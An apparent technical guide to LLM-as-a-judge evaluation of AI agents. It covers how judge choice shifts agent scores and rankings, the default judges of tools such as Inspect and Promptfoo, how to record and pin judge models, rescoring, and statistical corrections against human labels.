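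The study also counted votes among the six methods, using one judge model at a time. With GPT-5 mini, accepting a run when at least three methods passed it gave 90.0% precision and caught 93.3% of the successes. Requiring five votes raised precision to 95.1% but caught only 67.4% of the successes. By these figures, the first rule would pass about 55% of all runs and the second about 37%, from the same verdicts. The best threshold also depends on the judge model. For Qwen, which passes too many runs, requiring five votes balanced the two measures, with 87.1% precision and 87.8% of successes caught.

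### Where the order mostly survives

In several other benchmarks, changing only the judge model changed the order of the agents little. The clearest example is *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 agents on tasks that require real software tools. GPT-4o and QwQ-32B, as judges, ranked all 12 in the same order, and no agent's score differed by more than 1.6 points between the two. Even two agents only half a point apart under GPT-4o stayed in the same order under QwQ-32B.

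Judging is easy in MCPVerse, though, because the tasks have objective answers and the judge only needs to decide whether the agent's answer means the same as a stored one. A script scores the tasks that change files, so the choice of judge doesn't affect those scores.

Model rankings are less stable when the judge has more room for interpretation. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) replaced a DeepSeek judge with GPT-5.1 to assess the reasoning of eight models on 20 tasks in each of three areas. The rank correlation between the judges was 0.92 for Reddit tasks, where the judge mainly checked whether the reasoning cited the decisive evidence. It was 0.68 for Wikipedia and 0.62 for shopping tasks, where the judge had to weigh options such as a refund or a ban. The paper reports the higher correlation from two GPT-5.1 runs for each area, so typical agreement is probably lower.

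A score can also look stable because part of it doesn't come from the judge. *Omni-Persona* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models answer questions about people from images, recordings and text. About half the questions have no answer in the material, and for these a keyword search checks whether the model declined to answer. A judge model scores only the rest. When the researchers replaced the judge with two other models, the overall ranking of 11 models had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.91 with the original, but the correlation was only 0.63 to 0.66 for the judged questions alone. The test used single answers rather than agent runs, but the same problem arises whenever an agent's score combines code checks with a judge's verdicts. The evaluator has to compare the judged part separately to find out how much the judge matters.

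Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseClawBench*, compared how judges scored office work such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. They ranked 32 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. When the judge changed, strong combinations stayed near the top and weak ones near the bottom, but the middle of the ranking was less stable. Stronger judges were generally stricter. Zhong and colleagues advise against mixing scores from different judges in one leaderboard.

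Their main judge was Sonnet 4.6. The rank correlation between its scores and GPT-5.4's was 0.918 on text outputs and 0.866 on visual ones. These figures compare individual outputs, not whole agents, so they aren't directly comparable with the correlations above. *OmniaBench* (2026) likewise reports an average correlation of 0.821 between five judges across agent trajectories. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of the judges' disagreements, so agent rankings can be more stable than rankings of single runs.

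Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they are right. Zhong and colleagues had people score 24 text outputs and 24 visual ones. Sonnet's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.79 for text but −0.26 for visual work, even though Sonnet agreed closely with GPT-5.4 on visual work. With only 24 visual outputs, the true correlation could be slightly positive, but it is very unlikely to be near 0.866.

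### 9,874 pairs of verdicts

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ARE-bench*, published enough detail to show how a shift arises from individual verdicts. The benchmark gives agents tasks from real research projects and checks each result against a list of requirements, about 16 per task. Two judge models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash, gave pass or fail verdicts on the same requirements:

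| | Qwen: pass | Qwen: fail | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **DeepSeek: pass** | 8,043 | 67 | 8,110 |
| **DeepSeek: fail** | 648 | 1,116 | 1,764 |
| **Total** | 8,691 | 1,183 | 9,874 |

The judges agreed on 8,043 + 1,116 = 9,159 verdicts, or 92.8%. DeepSeek passed 82.1% of the requirements and Qwen passed 88.0%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 0.821 × 0.880 + 0.179 × 0.120 ≈ 0.744, and

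$$\kappa = \frac{0.928 - 0.744}{1 - 0.744} \approx 0.72.$$

In 648 of the 715 disagreements, DeepSeek failed a requirement that Qwen passed. The reverse happened in the other 67, so Qwen's pass rate was 5.9 percentage points higher ((648 − 67)/9,874). The judges agreed less on possible faults than they did overall, with Qwen passing 37% of the requirements that DeepSeek failed. Without human labels, we can't tell whether DeepSeek was too strict or Qwen too lenient.

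Lin and colleagues then compared the rankings of seven agents on 20 tasks, and included earlier verdicts from a third judge, GLM-5.3. By the average share of requirements met, the rank correlations between the judges were 0.964, 0.964 and 0.929. With seven agents, swapping one pair of neighbours gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.964,$$

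where $d_i$ is the number of places by which agent $i$ moves. A correlation of 0.929 means two such swaps. GPT-6.1 Sol came first under all three judges.

The ranking was a little less stable when a task counted as a success only if the agent met every requirement. The average correlation was 0.90, versus 0.95 with partial credit. An all-or-nothing rule magnifies small differences between judges. If a task had 15 independent requirements and a judge passed each with probability 0.95, the agent would pass the whole task 46% of the time. At 0.97, it would pass 63% of the time. Real requirements aren't independent, so the effect is usually smaller but in the same direction.

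### Why close agents swap places

A new judge reverses the order of two agents only if it raises the lower agent's score, relative to the higher agent's, by more than the original gap between them. In SkillForgeBench, scores fell by 7 to 11 points under the new judge, but the drops for any two agents differed by at most 3.5 points, so only agents less than 3.5 points apart could have switched places.

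Some differences between the changes arise by chance. Suppose two judges disagree on 7% of refund runs, and the second judge is the more lenient in nine out of ten disagreements, roughly as in ARE-bench. Suppose also that this pattern is the same for both agents and that the disagreements are independent. The probability that the agents swap places is then approximately:

| Gap under the first judge | 100 runs per agent | 1,000 runs per agent |
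|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 point | 39% | 19% |
| 3 points | 21% | 0.5% |
| 10 points | 0.3% | almost 0 |

*EvoWeb* (2026), which tests coding agents on web applications that change over time, replaced its default judge, Sonnet 4.6, with three other models in turn. Each new judge reversed the order of only two or three pairs of agents, all among GPT 5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, whose scores were within 0.015 of each other on a scale from 0 to 1. These three agents form only three pairs, so each new judge reversed most or all of them. The benchmark can show that the three agents perform similarly, but not which is best.

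Two agents can swap ranks by chance, but also because the judge makes different errors on each, for instance because one agent describes its failures more convincingly or its successes are harder to recognise. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) tested this by holding the judge fixed while the agents changed, and found that the judge's error could vary with the agent. On web tasks, the judges mostly became worse at detecting real differences between agents. On τ-bench's customer-service tasks, the judge in one case confidently chose the worse agent. Testing more runs makes a chance reversal less likely, but it would only make an error like this one look more certain.

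## Why the judge model should be named explicitly

Each of these comparisons used a deliberately chosen judge, but many evaluators write a rubric, leave the judge model out of the configuration and get whichever model the tool selects.

### How Inspect selects a judge

UK AISI gives this order of precedence for Inspect's built-in judge scorers:

1. If the scorer's code names a model, that model judges the runs.
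2. Otherwise, Inspect uses the model bound to the grader role. A role is a label in the task's code, and the person who runs the evaluation can decide which model fills it.
3. If no model fills the role, the model under evaluation judges its own runs.

The last rule lets someone with access to only one model run the evaluation, but it also changes the judge whenever the agent's model changes. Suppose the shop compares two support agents, one built on model X and one on model Y, and nobody has assigned a model to the grader role. As a judge, X has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.10, while Y has rates of 0.95 and 0.30. Each judge's rates are the same for both agents.

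| Who judges | Agent built on X (succeeds on 70%) | Agent built on Y (succeeds on 60%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| X judges both agents | 66% | 58% |
| Y judges both agents | 75.5% | 69% |
| Each model judges its own agent | 66% | 69% |

If either model judged both agents, the better agent would rank first. Under the fallback it ranks second, because it gets the stricter judge. This example assumes no self-preference, which could distort the comparison further in practice.

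A task's author can prevent this by marking the grader role as required with `ModelRole("grader", required=True)`. Inspect then raises an error if no model fills the role. UK AISI added this option in version 0.3.259, on August 16, 2026. A model named in the scorer's code can still take precedence, but Inspect has shown a warning when that happens since version 0.3.260.

Evaluators who write their own scorers can also easily make a model judge itself by accident. In UK AISI's examples, `get_model(role="grader")` requests the grader, while `get_model()` with no arguments returns the model under evaluation.

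Two Inspect bug fixes from September 2026 are a reason to check which model did the judging, even after assigning a model to the judge role. The first makes retried evaluations reuse the model roles recorded in the original log. Before that fix, a retry could apparently have used a different judge from the first attempt. The second concerns scorers with the role lookup switched off, which could grade with the wrong model when one task ran against several.

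### Defaults in other tools

Promptfoo chooses its default judge based on the credentials it finds, according to its *Model-graded metrics* guide. Its *LLM Rubric* guide lists Claude Sonnet 5 for an Anthropic key, Gemini 2.5 Pro for a Google AI Studio key and mistral-large-latest for a Mistral key. For an OpenAI key, *LLM Rubric* lists GPT-5, but *Model-graded metrics* lists GPT-6 Sol. The guides also differ on whether the built-in OpenAI judge gets a temperature of 0 or no temperature setting. Users can't tell from the documentation which is right, so they have to check what the tool actually ran.

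The agent's model can become the judge in Promptfoo too. If the evaluator sets the model under test in `defaultTest.provider` and doesn't configure a judge, that model grades its own output on most of the text-based criteria. Naming a judge in `defaultTest.options.provider` normally overrides this. In red-team runs, which test a system with attacks, Promptfoo checks the two fields in the opposite order, so an evaluator who has named a judge may still get the model under test. Listing the model under test elsewhere in the configuration avoids this.

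Other libraries start from a fixed default. Pydantic, which makes Python tools for working with data and language models, documented GPT-5.2 as its default judge in June 2026, though a function call can replace it. DeepEval, an open-source evaluation library, reads the judge's name from an environment variable, a setting stored outside the program, and uses GPT-5.4 if none is set. On Confident AI, the hosted platform from DeepEval's developers, a project setting determines the judge for every metric, so a colleague can change the judge without editing the evaluation's code.

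Fixed defaults change too. DeepEval's *2026* (2026), the library's changelog for the year, records one such change in November. The RAGAS metrics, which score systems that retrieve documents, had defaulted to gpt-3.5-turbo, a model OpenAI has deprecated. The new version uses the library-wide default. Installing the update changed the judge, probably to a far more capable one, but only for users whose code didn't name a model.

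Some interfaces avoid the problem by requiring users to specify a model. OpenAI's interface for graders has no default judge. Mastra, a framework for building agents, requires the judge's configuration to include a model and instructions, according to its *createLLMScorer* documentation. Databricks offers DeepEval's metrics through its own software and requires a model for those that use a judge, although DeepEval itself doesn't. A default judge is therefore a design choice, since the same metric can work without a default.

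### Two colleagues, one configuration

Suppose two colleagues at the shop use Promptfoo to score the same 100 saved refund replies. They share a configuration file that contains the rubric but doesn't name a judge model. One has an OpenAI key on their computer, so Promptfoo uses an OpenAI model as the judge, while the other has only an Anthropic key and gets Claude Sonnet 5.

To see what could follow, suppose that the agent succeeds on 60% of the requests, and that the judges have these invented error rates:

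| | Judge on the first computer | Judge on the second computer |
|---|---:|---:|
| True-positive rate | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Expected score | 66% | 56% |

If the shop requires 60% for release, one colleague would release the agent and the other wouldn't. Comparing their configuration files wouldn't explain why, because the files are identical.

The mistake could be harder to spot if the agent had also changed. Suppose the second colleague improves the agent until it succeeds on 70% of requests. The expected score on that computer is 62%, which looks like a drop of four points from the first colleague's 66%, so the team might discard a real improvement of ten points.

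One person working alone can have this problem too. Promptfoo can use a Codex or ChatGPT login to run its judge, but only if it finds no higher-priority API credentials, so adding such a key for another project could change the judge. Naming the judge in one line of the shared file would prevent all of these cases.

### The argument for naming the judge

The case for naming the judge rests on three premises:

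1. An agent's verdicts depend on which model judges it.
2. The difference between two judges isn't a constant that someone can subtract afterwards.
3. A default judge can vary with the machine, the software version or the agent under test.

If all three are true, readers can't properly interpret or reproduce a score unless they can identify its judge. They don't know which judge's errors the score contains, can't remove those errors with a standard correction, and may get a different judge by following the same instructions.

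One objection to the first premise is that rankings often stay the same when the judge changes, as they did in MCPVerse. The judge's name may matter little to a reader who only wants to know which agent is best on objective tasks like MCPVerse's. But the reader can't know in advance whether the ranking will hold, and changing the judge shifted the phone-agent pass rates enough to matter to anyone with a pass threshold.

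Those studies also used the same judge for every agent in a ranking, so they don't show that the ranking stays the same when each agent gets a different judge, as can happen under Inspect's fallback. In the example with models X and Y, either judge ranks the agents correctly when it scores both, but using a different judge for each agent reverses the order.

The second premise needs careful wording, because the difference is sometimes nearly constant, as in MA-Bench. For two judges with fixed error rates, the expected difference between their scores is

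$$s_1 - s_2 = (f_1 - f_2) + \left[(t_1 - f_1) - (t_2 - f_2)\right]\pi,$$

where $\pi$ is again the agent's true success rate. The difference is the same for all agents only if $t - f$ is the same for both judges. The two colleagues' judges meet this condition, since $t - f$ is 0.6 for each. A judge with rates of 0.95 and 0.05 doesn't. Compared with that judge, the one on the first computer gives 1 point more to an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and 19 points more to one that succeeds 20% of the time. Someone who measured the difference on the good agent and subtracted it from the poor agent's score would be off by 18 points.

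A more elaborate conversion could use both judges' error rates, but that requires knowing which judges they were, which is another reason to name them. It also assumes that each judge has the same error rates for every agent, which is often false.

The third premise is the easiest to establish, because the tools' documentation describes all three kinds of variation. It applies to some defaults more than others. If a report gives the exact version of a library with a fixed default, and nobody has changed that default, a reader can identify the judge indirectly, but writing the model's name would be simpler and safer.

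### Shared defaults and easy first runs

A shared default judge can make scores more comparable. If everyone who uses a library keeps its default, their results at least contain the same judge's errors, whereas scores from evaluators who each choose their own judge are hard to compare. Naming the common judge in the benchmark task provides the same benefit and preserves it when the library's default changes.

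Tessl, a company that measures how much written skills help coding agents, keeps the judge fixed and varies the model that does the task, because the judge's grading determines the improvement it measures. This is one company's practice and doesn't show how large the error would be if the judge changed.

Defaults also make it easier to start. Someone who has just written a first rubric may have one API key and no basis for choosing a judge, and an error about a missing grader could discourage them. Even letting the agent's model judge itself seems fine to me for a first trial, if the evaluator only wants to read a few verdicts and see whether the rubric makes sense.

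 The cost appears when somebody compares the score with another one or publishes it.

A tool could keep a default judge for trials and print the judge's name next to every score. A required role in Inspect is stricter because the person running the evaluation must choose a model, but they can decide which one. This matters for people without access to a particular company's models, who couldn't run a task that required one of them as the judge.

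### Names that don't identify a version

The most serious objection is that a name may not identify a fixed model. Some names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version. Promptfoo's default for Mistral users, mistral-large-latest, is one. An evaluator who specifies that name in the configuration could run the evaluation twice and get two different judges.

Retiring a model name can also change the judge. UK AISI noted in September 2026 that DeepSeek had retired the names deepseek-v4-flash and deepseek-v4-flash-vision-exp, and that requests for them now go to a newer model, V4.1 Flash. A configuration that uses either old name still runs, so the evaluator sees no error when the judge changes.

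One model name can refer to two versions at the same time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), ChatGPT received an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in August while Codex kept the July version under the same name, and OpenAI distinguishes them by month. This example concerns OpenAI's apps, but calling a judge only "GPT-5.6 Sol" would leave its version unclear.

Requests can also reach a different model from the one the evaluator asked for, because some services route requests between models and some switch to a fallback model after a refusal. For this reason, Inspect has calculated costs from the model that served the request since October 2026.

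A name is still useful, though these cases show that it is not enough. An evaluator can often do better by pinning the judge, which means requesting an identifier that refers to one fixed version. If the provider offers only an alias, the evaluator can record the dates of the calls and any model identifier returned with the replies, so that readers can at least narrow down which version was used.

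A provider can still withdraw a pinned model. After that, nobody can reproduce the verdicts by calling it again, but readers can still interpret the score using what others measured about that judge's leniency and biases. Evaluators who need to repeat the judging years later can use an open-weight model and keep a copy of the weights. They should also keep the software that runs it, because some verdicts from Mohammadi's support-desk judges changed after a software update.

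### A named judge can still be a bad one

Naming a judge makes its errors traceable but doesn't reduce them. A judge that passes 30% of the shop's failed refunds will still pass 30% of them after the shop names it. An unnamed default might well be more accurate. Naming the judge also doesn't prevent self-preference, because an evaluator can name the agent's own model in the configuration, though that model could still be a good judge on some tasks.

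Naming the judge model lets readers notice a problem with the choice and object to it. For example, a reader who sees that GPT-5 judged code written by GPT-5 can ask for a second judge.

### What to record

The judge's name belongs in a longer record, because the same model can give different verdicts under another prompt or setting. For the refund evaluation, the record might look like this:

| Item | Example |
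|---|---|
| Judge model | GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, with the exact identifier requested, the identifier returned and the dates of the calls |
| Settings | Reasoning off, temperature 0, no seed, and the limit on reply length |
| Prompt | The full template, and whether it included the trajectory or only the final reply |
| Rubric | The full text, with a version number |
| Scale | PASS and FAIL, converted to 1 and 0 |
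| Parser | The pattern that finds the grade, and the rule for unreadable replies |
| Repetition | One call per run, or the number of calls or judges and the rule for combining them |
| Software | Inspect 0.3.287 |

Interfaces that require the evaluator to name a model still have defaults for other settings. OpenAI's graders, for example, use medium reasoning effort unless the evaluator changes it. Settings for the agent can also apply to the judge. UK AISI warns that if an evaluator sets Inspect to fail a run whenever a model refuses a request, a refusal by the judge will also fail the run unless the judge has its own setting.

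DeepEval's changelog for 2026 shows why the less obvious items belong in the record, as it lists changes that could affect scores without a new judge model. In August, the developers reworded the prompts of several metrics and warned that borderline verdicts might shift slightly. Around the same time, they changed some metrics so that higher scores are better, which could make an old score mean the opposite of a new one. In November, they corrected how the scorer reads numbers that a model writes in several tokens. They also fixed a fault in the storage of earlier G-Eval results, which could return scores from the old rubric after an evaluator had made the rubric stricter.

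A tool's result file may omit details of how the judge scored an answer. The result object in Braintrust's *Autoevals*, a library of ready-made scorers, leaves out the inputs and the judge's prompt, so evaluators have to save them separately. Promptfoo added a display of the full grading prompt in December 2025, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). Pydantic lets evaluators attach a version label to a scorer and recommends updating the label whenever a change makes earlier scores invalid. It would make sense to update it when switching to a new judge model.

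### Rescoring old runs

Eventually, the provider will retire the shop's judge model, or the shop will find a better one. The new judge can then rescore the saved trajectories. Inspect has a command for scoring existing logs, and Promptfoo's enterprise version can regrade old red-team scans. A judge with tools also needs the saved state of the environment, such as the payment records at the end of each run.

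While the old judge is still available, it's best to have both judges assess the same runs. Suppose the shop does this with 200 saved refunds. The old judge passes 132 of them and the new one passes 120. The new judge fails 20 runs that the old one passed ($b$) and passes 8 that the old one failed ($c$). The score changes by $(c-b)/n$ = −12/200, or −6 points, with a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{200}\sqrt{28 - \frac{144}{200}} \approx 0.026.$$

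The 95% interval runs from about −11 to −1 points. If each judge had assessed a different set of 200 runs, the standard error would have been about 4.8 points instead of 2.6, and the shop couldn't have distinguished the change from chance. The 28 runs on which the judges disagreed are also the most worth reading, since they show what the new judge treats differently.

Only the judge should change in this comparison. When UK AISI changed how Inspect reads grades in August 2026, it warned that rescoring existing logs could shift both the scores and the number of scored runs. If the shop compared stored scores from July with a new judge's scores from December, it couldn't tell the effect of the Inspect change from the effect of the new judge. Rerunning the old judge with the current software separates the two and shows how much its verdicts vary by chance. The shop should check that neither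 judge is returning saved replies from an earlier run.

The 6-point drop applies to this agent on these tasks. Subtracting it from another agent's old score would repeat the mistake of treating the difference between judges as a constant, so the shop should rescore every agent it wants to compare. It should keep the old scores next to the new ones, each with its own record.

If the old judge is no longer available, the shop can still rescore all its saved trajectories with the new one and compare the agents on those scores. If it saved only the old scores, it can't connect the old results with the new ones, and any chart of the agent's progress should show a break where the judge changed.

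## Checking a judge against human labels and correcting the score

To measure how often the judge model was wrong about the refund runs, the shop needs people to label some of the same runs. With those labels, it can estimate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates and use them to correct the agent's score.

### Why published agreement figures don't carry over

Published tests of judge models are a poor substitute for labels from the task itself, because a judge's rank can change a lot between benchmarks. When Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa, Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th on MT-Bench to 5th on JudgeBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked in the top four on all three benchmarks in the study.

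Some of this movement happened because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench were close together. All 21 lay between 0.38 and 0.51, so small differences decided the order. But close scores don't fully explain Llama's fall, because its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28 and the best judge's was 0.88. A team that chose Llama for its MT-Bench rank would have got one of the weakest judges of correctness.

It also matters which agreement figure a study reports. On MT-Bench, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had a raw agreement of 0.85 and a kappa of 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but chance can't account for all of it. With three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie), judge and human would agree by chance about a third of the time, and a raw agreement of 0.85 would give

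$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78.$$

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes pairs that people labeled as ties. On RewardBench, where one answer in every pair is better, the average gap was only about 10 points. Comparing the two figures is of little use unless both come from the same runs.

### Labelling a sample of runs

For the refund agent, the shop could validate its judge like this:

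1. Two people use the rubric to label 20 or 30 runs independently. If they often disagree, the shop rewrites the rubric before going further.
2. The shop draws a random sample from the runs that the judge will score, including runs from every agent it wants to compare.
3. At least two people label each sampled run without seeing the judge's verdict. They get all the evidence they need, such as the payment records, even if the judge doesn't.
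4. The shop computes the kappa between the two people, then has them settle their disagreements. It keeps the original labels.
5. It splits the labelled runs into a development set, for improving the judge's prompt, and a held-out set.
6. It runs the finished judge on the held-out set and computes both error rates and kappa, separately for each agent.

The first step follows Chrome for Developers' guide *Build an expert judge*, which treats disagreement between experts as a sign of where the rubric needs work. How often humans agree with each other also shows how much agreement to expect from the judge. In the phone-agent study, pairs of annotators agreed on 88% of runs before discussion, so a judge that agrees with one annotator that often matches that person about as well as a second annotator would.

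The shop uses the held-out set to check that a prompt's low error rates aren't just luck. If it tries ten prompts and keeps the one with the fewest errors on the development set, that prompt probably did better partly by chance, and its error rates on that set will look too low. If the shop changes the prompt again after seeing the held-out results, it needs fresh labels for the final check.

Random sampling matters because labelling equal numbers of runs that the judge passed and failed can distort its measured error rates. Suppose the agent succeeds on 600 of 1,000 runs, and the judge passes 570 of the successes and 60 of the 400 failures. To see more failures, the shop labels 50 of the runs that the judge passed and 50 that it failed. The judge's false-positive rate is 0.15, but this sample will give an estimate of about 0.09 because it contains too few of the runs that the judge passed.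 The shop can correct the estimate by weighting each labelled run by 630/50 if the judge passed it and 370/50 if the judge failed it.

Teams need to validate a judge repeatedly. Anthropic describes how Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, moved from manual grading to judge models with periodic human calibration. If only the judge changes, a team can test the new one on runs it has already labelled, but it has to label new runs if the agent changes.

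### From the observed pass rate to the true one

Suppose the held-out set contains 100 runs from one agent, and people label 60 as successes and 40 as failures. The judge passes 57 of the successes and 6 of the failures. Its true-positive rate $t$ is 0.95, its false-positive rate $f$ is 0.15, and its kappa is 0.81.

With successes and failures written separately, the earlier formula for the expected score is

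$$s = \pi t + (1-\pi) f,$$

where $\pi$ is again the agent's true success rate.

With this judge, agents that succeed on 60% and 50% of requests get the following scores:

$$0.60 \times 0.95 + 0.40 \times 0.15 = 0.63$$

$$0.50 \times 0.95 + 0.50 \times 0.15 = 0.55$$

Both scores are too high. The gap between them has shrunk from 10 points to 8 because $t - f$ is 0.80. Statisticians call $t - f$ Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes successes and failures at the same rate.

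Solving the equation for $\pi$ gives the correction:

$$\pi = \frac{s - f}{t - f}$$

A score of 0.63 becomes (0.63 − 0.15)/0.80 = 0.60, and 0.55 becomes 0.50. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula only makes sense if $t$ is greater than $f$, and it can give impossible results. For example, if the judge passed 10% of an agent's runs, the estimated true success rate would be −6%. Either chance produced the low score, or the estimated error rates don't fit that agent.

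### Agents with different error rates

The correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the labelled runs and on the runs it scores. Suppose the second agent describes its failures so convincingly that the judge passes 35% of them instead of 15%. The shop labels 100 runs from each agent and pools the labels:

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---:|---:|
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |
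| False-positive rate | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Judge's score | 63% | 65% |
| Corrected with pooled labels | 53.5% | 56.5% |
| Corrected with the agent's own labels | 60% | 50% |

The judge ranks the worse agent first. The pooled labels contain 90 failures, and the judge passes about 26% of them. That rate is too high for one agent and too low for the other, which only separate labels for each agent can show. The pooled correction applies the same formula to both scores, and a higher score always gives a higher result, so it can't restore the correct order. It widens the false lead from 2 points to 3.

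Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The answer key showed that Gemma was 4.8 points better, but neither judge could tell. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points:

| Estimate | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
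|---|---:|---:|
| Answer key | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Corrected with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |

With Mistral Large as the judge, $t - f$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The shared correction magnified the wrong model's lead. Its figures match the raw gap divided by the judge's $t - f$ on Qwen's answers (−12.7/0.38 ≈ −33). The 95% interval ran from −49 to −19, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. With separate error rates, the interval ran from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was better.

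Fiedler recommends reporting $t - f$ for each model, along with the difference between models and its confidence interval. If the interval excludes zero, the evaluator shouldn't use the same error rates for both models. Sharing rates can still mislead when the interval includes zero. On mathematics questions, the intervals included zero and the two models were almost tied, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead of 6 or 9 points, depending on the judge. It also helps to compare $t$ and $f$ separately. A judge with $t = 0.95$ and $f = 0.35$ on one agent and $t = 0.80$ and $f = 0.20$ on another has the same $t - f$ on both, but it is 15 points more lenient towards the first.

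### How uncertain a corrected score is

The error rates are themselves estimates. The shop's judge passed 6 of 40 failures, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from 7% to 29%. If the judge passes 63% of the agent's other runs, a 7% false-positive rate would put the true success rate at 64%, and a 29% rate would put it at 52%. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2026) points out that the common practice of using judge scores without human labels accounts for sampling variation but ignores uncertainty about the judge's quality.

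Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that covers both. It rests on the approximate variance of the corrected score,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\pi) \approx \frac{1}{(t-f)^2}\left[\frac{s(1-s)}{n} + \frac{\pi^2\, t(1-t)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-\pi)^2 f(1-f)}{m_0}\right],$$

where $n$ is the number of runs that only the judge has assessed, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the numbers of labelled successes and failures. (Their full interval also adds a few imaginary observations to each rate, which makes it more reliable in small samples.) With 1,000 judged runs and the shop's 100 labels, the standard error is 4.0 points, so the 95% interval is about 52% to 68%. If the shop treated the error rates as exactly known, it would report 56% to 64%. Judging more runs barely helps, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard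 error of 3.5 points.

In simulations with 1,000 judged runs and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues' intervals contained the true success rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never did, except at the few success rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. But the corrected intervals can be wide. If a judge with rates of 0.90 and 0.30 passes 30% of runs, an interval narrower than 10 points requires about 200 labels, split evenly between successes and failures, even with unlimited judged runs.

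With so many labels, the shop could ignore the judge and report the human success rate. Lee and colleagues found that, for a judge equally accurate on successes and failures, the correction can be more precise than the human rate only if that accuracy exceeds about 85%, and even then only for success rates near 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on pairs of answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1 mini was on an easier benchmark.

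Combining the two sources is usually better than choosing between them. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts its average error on the labelled ones. If the judge passes 63% of the labelled runs and people pass 60%, the shop subtracts 3 points. A tuned version starts from the human labels instead:

$$\hat\pi = \pi_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(s - s_{\text{lab}})$$

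Here $\pi_{\text{lab}}$ and $s_{\text{lab}}$ are the human and judge pass rates on the labelled runs, and $s$ is the judge's pass rate on the others. The evaluator chooses the weight $\lambda$ that minimises the variance. If the judge is useless, $\lambda$ goes to zero and only the human labels count. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the inverted formula, provided that the labelled runs are a random sample of all the runs. For the shop's 100 labels and 1,000 judged runs, the formulas give:

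| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels alone | 4.9 points | 50% to 70% |
| Inverted pass-rate formula | 4.0 points | 52% to 68% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.4 points | 53% to 67% |
| Tuned version | 3.1 points | 54% to 66% |

The tuned version also did best in Fiedler's tests. In the biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

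An evaluator may only need to know whether an agent meets a required standard. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests this using a judge's verdicts and estimated error rates. When the judge was reliable, this test correctly passed more models than a test based on human labels alone, but prediction-powered inference usually did even better.

Other methods give intervals for several judges or agents at once. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, fits one Bayesian regression to all the scores, with a term for each grader, human or model, and one for each system under test. Another term for each pairing of grader and system shows whether a judge favours a particular system. The examples use simulated data, so they show what the method can estimate but not how real judges behave.

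*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ranks models from pairwise verdicts with no human labels. The method estimates how well each judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones and gives more weight to the judges that do it better. In the paper's simulations, treating all judges as equal produced uncertainty intervals that missed the true values more often as the data grew, because the intervals shrank around a biased estimate. But the method measures each judge against the ranking the judges produce together, so it can't detect an error they all share.

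### Bounds on the judge's error rates

With few labels, estimates of the error rates can be far off. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the damage by restricting the rates to a plausible range, a method they call constrained maximum likelihood. It looks for the values of $\pi$, $t$ and $f$ that make all the observed verdicts most probable. In the notation used here, it maximises

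$$57\log(\pi t) + 3\log(\pi(1-t)) + 6\log((1-\pi)f) + 34\log((1-\pi)(1-f)) + P\log s + F\log(1-s).$$

The first four terms come from the shop's 100 labelled runs. $P$ and $F$ are the numbers of unlabelled runs that the judge passes and fails, and $s$ is again $\pi t + (1-\pi)f$.

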